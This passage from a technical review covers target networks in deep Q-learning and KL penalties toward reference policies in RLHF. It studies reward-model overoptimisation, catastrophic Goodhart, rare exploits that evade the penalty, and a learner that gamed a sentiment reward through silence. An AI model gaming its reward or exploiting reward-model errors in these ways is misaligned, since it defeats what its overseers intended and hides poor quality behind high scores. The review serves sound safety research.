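T is the worst-case multiplier for one ordinary TD step, and F is the worst-case multiplier for a fully fitted refresh. For small enough steps, λ is the curvature of the fitting problem in its flattest direction, where the learner approaches the target most slowly. Training converges, up to noise, if C is below 1. A longer interval shrinks q, so T has less influence and C approaches F. A long interval can therefore compensate for poor conditioning in the TD update, but only if full fitting is itself stable.

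Fellows and colleagues illustrate the bound with F = 0.85, T = 1.5 and α = 0.1. By their formula, 28 steps per refresh are enough when λ = 1, and 275 are enough when λ = 0.1. The bound is a sufficient condition, so shorter intervals may also work. Because the step size stays fixed, sampling noise leaves a residual error. A smaller step size reduces this error but lengthens the interval.

The two-state example, where F is 2γ, fails the requirement that F be below 1 unless γ is below 0.5. Fellows and colleagues propose a regularisation term that does not change the solutions of the TD equation, and argue that it can always make full fitting stable. That claim is too strong for the two-state example. The term changes H and J by the same amount, so J − H stays at 2γ − 1. When γ is above 0.5, J is therefore larger than H however the term is set, and J/H can fall below 1 in size only if H is negative.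 The learner then moves away from its target instead of fitting it.

They also tested the refresh interval on Baird's counterexample, a small linear problem designed to make off-policy TD learning diverge. With a step size of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, training diverged when they refreshed the copy every 1, 5 or 10 steps, though more slowly as the interval grew. It converged at intervals of 500 steps or more. This is good evidence that the mechanism is real, though in a problem where the estimator could represent the correct values exactly.

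*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) describes the effect of the interval on linear estimators as a change of preconditioner, a matrix that rescales each update without changing the equation to solve. Ordinary TD learning applies the same step size in every direction. Full fitting rescales by the inverse of the features' covariance, which in the three-state example cancels the nine-to-one imbalance in sampling. Intermediate intervals lie between the two. Wu and colleagues prove that convergence at either extreme doesn't imply convergence at the other. They also find that if some features are linear combinations of others, taking more steps towards the same target can cause divergence unless the learning rate is lowered.

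These results concern the evaluation of a fixed policy. Q-learning instead predicts a value for each action and builds its targets from the highest-valued action in the next state. When a change in the weights changes which action that is, the update switches from one matrix to another. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, requires stability under every possible sequence of switches. If full fitting meets that condition and the step size is within a stated range, Q-learning converges exactly for all sufficiently long refresh intervals and all sufficiently slow moving averages. Lee's main proofs leave out sampling noise, and stability at both extremes does not guarantee stability at the intervals in between.

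Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, obtain convergence for several linear algorithms that would otherwise diverge. As well as using a lagged copy, they add two projections to its moving-average update and penalise large weights. Training then converges to the solution of a regularised equation, which differs somewhat from the solution without the penalty.

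### Experiments on Atari games

Target networks became standard before most of this theory existed. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2015, learned Atari games from screen images. It used a periodically refreshed copy together with a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the program draws random samples for training. The paper included an ablation, a comparison in which the team removed each component in turn. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, a set of lecture slides, gives the scores in rounded form:

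| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay raised scores more than the lagged copy did in every game except Seaquest. Adding the copy to replay raised the score in all five games, by between 21% in Enduro and 252% in Seaquest. Each score is the best average from any evaluation during training, across three learning rates, so a run that reached a good score and then collapsed would look the same as a stable one.

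Van Hasselt and colleagues measured stability more directly. They trained variants of DQN on 57 games with 336 combinations of settings and three repetitions of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They counted a run as soft-diverged if any estimate exceeded that limit. Plain Q-learning soft-diverged in 61% of runs, and the two variants that took their target values from a lagged copy were the most stable.

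Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it picks the action with the highest estimate, which often has a large upward error. Using one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it reduces this bias. A variant that chose the action with the lagged copy but took its value from the current network helps explain why the copy stabilizes learning. This variant soft-diverged in 33% of runs, so correcting the overestimation removed a good part of the instability, and taking the values from the copy removed more.

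No run in the experiment diverged without limit, though estimates often climbed past a million before returning to a plausible range. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding one more trainable parameter, which let the values grow at first and then converge to zero. But more flexibility didn't reliably prevent the problem, as larger networks soft-diverged more often on Atari. The linear examples help explain what can go wrong, but they predict much worse failures than deep Q-learning usually suffers.

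### Replacing the target copy with a penalty

*Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (Piché, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) splits the target-network update into an ordinary TD update and a remainder that depends on the gap between the learner and the copy. In the two-state example, the remainder pulls w towards w̄ with a strength of 2γ. A designer can't adjust that strength separately, because γ is part of the problem's definition and determines how far ahead the program looks.

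The remainder can also push the learner away from its older self. If the second state's feature is −2 instead of 2, an ordinary TD step multiplies the weight by 1 − α(1 + 2γ), which is 0.702 for γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, so training converges quickly. With a lagged copy, the remainder has a strength of −2γ, so it pushes the learner away. Full fitting multiplies the weight by −1.98 at each refresh, so the estimates alternate in sign and grow. Training still converges with a refresh every 10 steps but diverges with one every 11. This is a small instance of a theorem by Piché and colleagues that a target network can cause divergence in a problem that TD learning would solve without it.

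Their alternative, functional regularisation, takes the targets from the current network and adds a penalty,

(κ/2) × (v(s) − v̄(s))²,

averaged over states, where v̄ is the lagged copy's prediction and κ is a strength that the designer chooses. The method keeps the copy but moves it from supplying targets to the role that a reference policy has in preference training. If ordinary TD learning converges, a small enough κ and a long enough refresh interval preserve that convergence. The penalty doesn't rescue the original two-state example. With κ = 2 and γ = 0.99, each fully fitted refresh still multiplies the weight by 1.96.

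Piché and colleagues tested both methods in Four Rooms, a maze on an 11 by 11 grid for which they could compute the true values. The methods performed about equally when the data were close to on-policy. When the program chose random actions at least half the time, the target network did much worse. At half, its best update interval was 100 steps. Estimates exceeded the possible range with an interval of 10 steps, and learning became very slow with more than 250.

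Functional regularisation raised DQN's score in all six Atari games tested, for instance from 7,321 to 10,118 in Q*bert. Double DQN, which corrects for overestimation, did better with it in four games and worse in two. Rainbow, a more elaborate descendant of DQN, gained in two games, lost in one and showed no clear difference in the other three. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the team tuned κ but left the target network's refresh interval at its usual setting. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a lagged copy must supply the targets.

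### Training without a copy

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, replace the lagged copy with LayerNorm, a change to the network that rescales a layer's activity to a standard size for each input. The two-state example diverges because the second state's feature is twice as large as the first's. If rescaling gave both a feature of 1, the multiplier would be 1 − α(1 − γ), and training would converge. With only one feature, this would also make the two states indistinguishable, but a wide layer has many features that can distinguish them.

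Gallici and colleagues prove that TD learning converges for a sufficiently wide network with LayerNorm and a penalty on large weights, even with off-policy data. The theorem assumes decaying step sizes, the setting in which a lagged copy doesn't help. A strong weight penalty pulls predictions towards zero, so Gallici and colleagues recommend using it sparingly. On Baird's counterexample, LayerNorm removed most of the instability and a small weight penalty removed the rest. LayerNorm alone was enough in all their other environments.

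Their algorithm, PQN (parallelised Q-network), also drops the large replay buffer and gathers fresh experience from many simulated environments at once. On a ten-game Atari benchmark it outscored PPO, the usual baseline, and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. On the full set of 57 games it matched Rainbow's median score about 50 times faster, though it needed somewhat more gameplay. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, it reached 16% of the maximum score against 15.3% for PPO.

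PQN differs from DQN in several ways, including targets that combine rewards over many steps, so we can't tell from its speed how much a target network slows training. When Gallici and colleagues restored a large replay buffer, the final score stayed the same and training took about six times as long. The main paper's ablations don't include a version with the target network restored. They do show that LayerNorm greatly improves PQN's scores, so designers shouldn't expect the same result from deleting the target network in an ordinary DQN.

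*Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN with a different network for processing the screen image, and also trains without a target network or a replay buffer. Other recent work keeps the lagged copy and tries to reduce the problems caused by its lag. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026) give more weight to experiences on which the copy and the current network closely agree, so that outdated targets have less influence. They report a median gain of 38% in peak score on the ten-game benchmark, with less than 4% more training time. Peak scores have the same limitation here as in the DQN ablation, and the two networks may also agree because they share an error.

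### Where a target network leaves the learner

Plain target-network schemes do not change which values are correct. Like a penalty towards a moving average, the lagged copy does not change the points where training can settle. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point about methods that infer rewards from recorded behaviour, where a fully fitted copy changes the path of training but not where it ends.

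The rewards and the data determine what the learner converges to. If a game awards points for a glitch, a more stable estimator will learn the glitch's value more reliably, and the policy built on it will use the glitch. The target network does not preserve the learner's original behaviour, because the initial network is untrained and the first refresh replaces it. When training succeeds, the target network ends up identical to the learner.

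## Proofs that staying close to the reference can fail to protect

Unlike a target network, a KL penalty towards a reference policy is meant to protect against errors in the reward model. As in Ziegler and colleagues' work, it keeps the learner near the kind of responses that the reward model learned from, where there should be fewer errors to exploit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as the penalty's main purpose in RLHF, and cites measurements in which true quality falls once the divergence grows too large.

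Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the argument into a theorem. They require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward on the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference. If a new policy raises the average proxy reward by G, the true reward rises by at least

(G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

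Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x), of the new policy's behaviour P from the reference's behaviour Q. To prove the bound, we can split the proxy into a multiple of the true reward and an error that is uncorrelated with that reward under the reference. The error has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and a divergence of χ² can move any average by at most √χ² standard deviations.

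With r = 0.8, a policy that gains 1 on the proxy at χ² = 1 must gain at least 0.5 in true reward. With the same proxy gain at χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, which does not guarantee any improvement. So staying close has a provable benefit, and the learner must stay closer when the proxy is weaker.

RLHF penalises KL divergence, though, which limits rare events much less strictly. Under a KL limit of 1 nat, a learner can give a response 9.5% of the time even if the reference gave it one time in a million. If the reference gave it one time in a trillion, the learner can still give it 4.3% of the time. This happens because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which causes much of the trouble described below.

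### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then reaches any average reward you name, at any divergence above zero. The policy copies the reference almost all the time, but gives a share c/t of its answers to responses that score above t. Those answers add at least about c to the average reward. The cost is roughly

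(c/t) × ln((c/t) / q),

where q is the share that the reference gave them. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t rises.

The table compares a power law, q = t⁻³, with an exponential tail, q = e⁻ᵗ, for c = 10. The average reward rises by about 15 with the power law and about 10 with the exponential tail.

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t | Cost with a power law (nats) | Cost with an exponential tail (nats) |
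| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the exponential tail, raising the average score by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats from the reference. With the power law, a learner could raise it by 1,500 with a divergence of 0.034 nats, by drawing one answer in a thousand from responses that score above a million. In that case the penalised objective has no maximum, whatever the value of β.

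If the true value is light-tailed, its average under the policy must approach its average under the reference as the divergence goes to zero. The policy then has an enormous proxy reward but is no better than the original model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The problem would be hard to notice from a sample of the policy's answers, because nearly all of them match the reference.

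This result holds whether or not the error is independent of the true value, but the corresponding reassuring result assumes independence. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. The best policy contains the factor exp((V + X)/β), where V is the true value and X is the error. This factor splits into exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so selecting for error doesn't interfere with selecting for value.

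Independence matters a lot here. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to responses within one standard deviation of the average, and none to the rest. The proxy is correct on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses. However hard we select on the score, average true value levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but responses near the top of the noisy band reach a high score more easily.)

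The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a language model with a limited response length, because such a model has finitely many possible responses and therefore a highest reward. It is still relevant in practice if scores behave like a heavy tail over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested this on two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed in all but one case, which was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of divergence from the reference and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

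So catastrophic Goodhart probably doesn't explain the overoptimisation seen with models like these. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is dependence between error and quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same result, argues that heavy tails are more likely in open-ended tasks. For example, programs that exploit a bug in a physics simulator can score thousands of times the normal reward, and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

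A reader of the post objected that training would have to sample the extreme responses in order to learn them, and that such outliers would be easy to catch. This seems right for current methods, since in the bottom row of the table the reference produces a response above the threshold only once in 10¹⁸ samples. The theorem shows that such a policy scores highly on the objective, but not that training could find it. The reply was that future methods might learn from situations they simulate internally, where people couldn't inspect the rewards.

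### When the reference is a prediction of people

The reference policy in language-model training is usually an approximation, since it began as a predictor of human text. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether a learner that stays close to a predictor of trusted people also stays close to the people themselves.

A small KL divergence from a predictor trained to imitate people doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the people themselves. Suppose the people never take a certain action, and the predictor gives it a probability of 0.001 but otherwise matches them. The people's divergence from the predictor is only about 0.001 nats, so the predictor is excellent by the standard of imitation training. A learner that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes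 an action they never take.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more worrying result about an ideal predictor, a Bayesian mixture of every computable hypothesis about how the people behave. The mixture weights each hypothesis by 2 to the power of minus its program length in bits. For any of these hypotheses and any event that has never happened, there is a twin hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts behaviour that maximises the learner's reward. Data from before the event cannot favour the original over the twin. The twin's program is Δ bits longer, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy, so the predictor must reserve at least 2^−Δ of its probability for the twins.

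After the event, the learner can switch to maximising reward for the rest of its life, and its total divergence from the reference will grow by at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 1,000, that would be 693 nats, which over a million tokens averages 0.0007 nats per token, too little to notice on a training chart. Resetting the reference after the switch would remove even this divergence.

More demonstrations hardly help. They leave fewer simple events unseen, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. However, the theorem is about an uncomputable predictor, and the danger also depends on the premise that near-maximal reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues support that premise with earlier work on agents that gain reward by taking control of how people provide it.

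Cohen and colleagues tested part of the mechanism in an experiment. Mixtral, a language model, played a student in a conversation, and a learner played the teacher. The learner's reward was a sentiment classifier's score for each of the student's replies, and its reference policy was also Mixtral. The learner had a built-in hard limit on its divergence from the reference policy, either 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

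The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and silence leaves room for many such replies. The 20-nat learner also switched from double to single spacing to fit more in. Both learners used most of their divergence budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so continuing it added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent for the 10-nat learner and more frequent for the 20-nat learner, although the divergence per token was lower. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's transcripts to the 20-nat learner's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat learner's 85% of the time.

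A limit of 10 nats on total divergence lets a learner fully adopt any behaviour that the reference showed one time in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that so many real teachers would stay silent when a student apologises, and conclude that the learner moved further from people than from the predictor. Their judgement is a guess about the training data, which may contain plenty of broken or repetitive text. The experiment also had only seven runs, and the team discarded one because the learner hadn't gained much reward. Still, the transcripts clearly show that the divergence comes at the start, which is a good reason to track the total as well as the average per token.

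Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, based on the rule "don't do anything I mightn't do". The reference keeps a set of hypotheses about how people act that remain plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The pessimistic reference assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If one of the hypotheses is true, this reference never gives an action more probability than people do. A learner's divergence from the reference is then at least as large as its divergence from people, so limiting the first also limits the second.

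The guarantee is strong, but nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a large model. Cohen and colleagues mention an ensemble of models as a possible approximation but are reluctant to rely on one where the outcome could be catastrophic.

### Narrow policies by design

Even with a correct reward and perfect training, the penalised objective can specify a policy with little variety. The formula for the best policy gives the ratio between any two responses:

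ln(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = ln(ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, apply the formula for the best KL-regularized policy to commonly used settings. Suppose the reference gives two responses the same probability, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β = 0.001. The best policy then makes the higher-scoring response e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that the penalty prevents collapse because every response keeps a probability above zero. That is technically true, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

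If two responses have equal rewards, the best policy keeps the reference's ratio between their probabilities, whatever the penalty weight β. Automatic checkers usually give every correct answer a reward of 1, so if the reference used one correct method 15 times as often as another, the best policy does too. Calling this collapse is a stretch, since the learner keeps all the reference's variety among correct answers. But weakening the penalty won't increase the rarer methods' share of correct answers.

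GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either. Across different values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model had favoured. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because it predicts that the learner would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, something about the training itself narrowed the policy further.

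Mode collapse has at least two possible explanations. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes it to the usual order of the KL divergence. In its experiments, putting the reference first preserved several styles of solution, while the usual order left one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the order changes the best policy but not the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses. Any advantage the reversed order has in preserving variety among those responses must therefore come from how training proceeds or from limits on what the model can represent.

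Their own remedy changes the reward. Every response y that scores above a threshold gets

r(z) + β × ln(ρ(z)/ρ(y)),

where z is the good response that the reference gives most often. The bonus for rarity exactly cancels the reference's preference, so the best policy gives all good responses the same probability. With this change, many runs of the number task kept both answers. In a test on open-ended chat, the score from a separate reward model rose from 1.28 to 1.45 with the usual penalty, and to 1.60 with the reversed one. The standard errors were about 0.1, so only the second gain is reasonably clear.

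I am wary of using this remedy with a flawed reward. If an exploit scores above the threshold, the best policy makes it as likely as each honest answer, however rare it was in the original model. That rarity may have been the user's main protection.

### Keeping the flaws

The cancellation that preserves a rare method's share also preserves the original model's bad tendencies. Suppose the original model gives a flattering but wrong answer three times as often as a blunt correct one, and the reward model scores them equally. The best policy keeps the three-to-one ratio for every β. Resetting the reference doesn't change the ratio either, because the two answers' rewards are equal in every round.

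When the reward does favour the correct answer, the penalty limits the improvement. In the earlier two-response example with β = 1, a model that gave the better answer 10% of the time ended at 23%. KL divergence depends only on probabilities, so the penalty discourages changes to harmful habits as well as useful ones.

The penalty is also an average over the training prompts only. An average divergence of 0.1 nats is compatible with 100 nats on one prompt in a thousand. Neither the reward nor the penalty directly affects the model's behavior on prompts that never appear in training, but that behavior may still change because all prompts share the same weights. A low divergence measured on arithmetic problems therefore isn't evidence that the model still refuses dangerous requests.

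A similar gap arises when a program takes many actions in a row. Suppose it raises the chance of an irreversible action from 0.01% to 1% per step. The divergence at each step is only 0.036 nats, but the chance that the action happens at least once in 100 steps rises from 1% to 63%.

### Stronger penalties and better references

Raising β spreads probability more evenly across responses with different rewards, but it has no effect on the ratio between equally rewarded responses, and no finite β is enough against a heavy tail. A tight enough limit on total divergence would restrict the switch that Cohen and colleagues describe, but a fixed cap isn't a clear solution for heavy tails either. Kwa and colleagues expect a learner at the cap to gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

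Changing the measure of distance looks more promising. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that χ² divergence limits how much larger a reward model's error can be on the learner's responses than on the reference's. They add a χ² term to the KL penalty. If rewards span a range R, a response's probability can then rise by a factor of only about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone.

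Their four-response example shows the difference. The reference gives a safe response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of labelled comparisons. The fourth response, worth 0, takes up the rest. With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the reward model has no evidence about which is better. If it swaps their rewards, the KL penalty at β = 0.05 leads to a policy that gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. Adding the χ² term reduces this to 0.5%.

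The KL penalty would work in this small case with a better choice of β. At β = 0.145, the penalized policy's reward is only 0.03 below that of the safe response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues give a more elaborate construction in which the penalty fails for every β.

The χ² divergence also helps with many heavy tails. In the power-law table, the policy in the bottom row has a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats but a χ² of about 100 million. The bound on how far an average can move applies whenever the reward has a finite variance under the reference. It fails for still heavier tails, including some models of financial returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests capping the factor by which any action's probability can rise, or limiting the reward. Capping the factor at 10 would hold the expected harm from any rare action to at most 10 times its original level. Limiting the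 reward is easy, but once a trading program's loss reached the limit, a larger loss would carry no extra penalty.

Replacing KL divergence with another measure does not always help. Cohen and colleagues show that if the limit applies to total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes), only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the reference is perfectly trustworthy. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions that the reference never takes.

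For programs that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations that the two policies reach, as well as their choices in each one. They report that this led to higher true reward than the usual penalty on actions in simulated traffic, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in RLHF. The right penalty strength depends on r, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sets it in proportion to √(1 − r²). Designers can only estimate r, since they can't observe the true reward directly.

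The remaining option is a reference that people have good reason to trust, such as a policy learned from expert demonstrations, but such a policy can be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested a reference whose average action reached 60% of the best possible performance, and gradually reduced its variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded and training became unstable.

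An older copy of the learner avoids that problem at the start, because the two policies are identical. People can also test the copy thoroughly before training begins. But the results, like the correlation r in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, apply only to that copy, so people would have to repeat the tests after every reset.

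## Experiments with frozen, reset and averaged references in reinforcement learning

Proofs can show that a KL penalty may fail, but experiments are needed to measure how often a trained learner exploits its reward model and how much the reference matters when it does. Human evaluation is expensive because labelers would have to judge many responses from every checkpoint, so most experiments use a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the learner trains using only the proxy's scores. Researchers can then score the learner with the gold model at any point. If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the learner is overoptimising.

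Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built the standard version of this test bed. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which removed the inconsistency of human labels. The learner was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3-series model already fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

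Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the learner's KL divergence from its starting point. The gain in gold score is roughly

d × (a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning, and

d × (a − b d) for best-of-n sampling,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting level once the divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Under the second, this happens at four times the peak divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

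Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter learner gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. Since the gold score does fall after its peak, some of the errors must be of another kind, which fits Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that errors depend on quality.

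Researchers still use the test bed. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and fitted a law that includes the amount of preference data. Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

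The gold model is itself a learned reward model, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it shared its architecture with the proxies. An exploit that raises both models' scores would count as an improvement.

### What the frozen penalty changed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty and tested its effect separately. At any given divergence from the original model, a stronger penalty gave a higher proxy score but the same gold score. For the gold score, a stronger penalty only made the learner settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect as ending an unpenalised run early. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

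Gao and colleagues used PPO, which also contains an implicit penalty for moving away from a recent policy, and this slows divergence from the original. They report that the implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit one, and that they didn't know why. They ran no controlled comparison, so this only suggests that a moving reference might have an effect that a frozen one lacks.

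They also found that, for the same gain in gold score, reinforcement learning diverged far more from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did. A learner can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward but still add to the divergence. Later papers often compare anchors by plotting quality against divergence from the starting model. A method can look better on such a plot because it produces better responses or because it makes fewer irrelevant changes.

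### Earlier ways to move the anchor

Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, resets the learner instead of the reference. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the method keeps a moving average of the learner's weights. Every R steps, it replaces the learner with that average and then restarts the average from the original model.

Restarting the average from the original model keeps some of the original weights in it. If the learner moves at a steady speed, with η = 0.99 and R = 100, the original weights make up 37% of each average, and the learner eventually moves back and forth between distances of 100 and 200 steps from its starting point. With R = 1,000, the original's share falls to 0.004%, and the learner would have to travel a distance of about 21 million steps before the resets balanced its movement. So Elastic Reset can limit drift, but only if the interval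 is short compared with the memory of the average. In its first tests, on a translation task and on training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, it gave a better trade-off between task score and drift than earlier methods.

TR-DPO applies a moving reference to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a file of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO minimises

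−ln σ(β × m), where m = ln(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − ln(ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)).

Here y₁ is the preferred response, y₂ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The margin m measures how much more strongly the learner favours y₁ over y₂ than the reference does. Each pair's influence on the next update is proportional to σ(−βm). At the start m = 0 and this factor is 0.5. With β = 0.05 and m = 60, it falls to 0.047. A reset returns every margin to zero and the factor to 0.5, so pairs that the learner had already fitted influence training more strongly again.

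Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted this effect because DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. The lost probability must go to responses that aren't in the data, and it is hard to recover once the updates have become small. In a toy problem with 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved probability to such responses, and updating the reference reduced this shift.

The results on language models were good but uneven. In summarisation with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred TR-DPO to DPO by 49.4% to 41.0% when the reference was reset every 512 steps. When the reference was a moving average, GPT-4 preferred DPO by 47.8% to 40.0%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, resets raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 model from 18.2% with DPO to 27.7%. When training started from a version already tuned to follow instructions, the rate rose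 only from 40.3% to 42.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores on this benchmark from an earlier paper that used the same setup.

They also used GPT-4 to rate responses to 150 provocative prompts and compared the ratings at different divergences from the starting model. At large divergences, the versions with a moving reference scored higher, and ordinary DPO with a lower β didn't match them. These ratings are a useful check, but GPT-4 also makes errors, and nobody knows how they relate to the errors in the preference data.

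WARP (2024) uses a moving average of the learner as the reference policy in reinforcement learning. Zhang and Ba describe its penalty as covering the whole response at once, which matters in their own experiments.

### Resets against a fixed penalty

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets with a gold reward model, so their experiments can distinguish better responses from higher proxy scores. The learners summarised Reddit posts, and Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, supplied the gold scores. The team also used Skywork to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries and trained the proxies on those labels.

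The learners were open models from the Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. The team trained them with a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the runs with resets, the team replaced the reference policy with a copy of the learner every 200 steps. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary.

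| Learner | Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, frozen reference | GRPO, resets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

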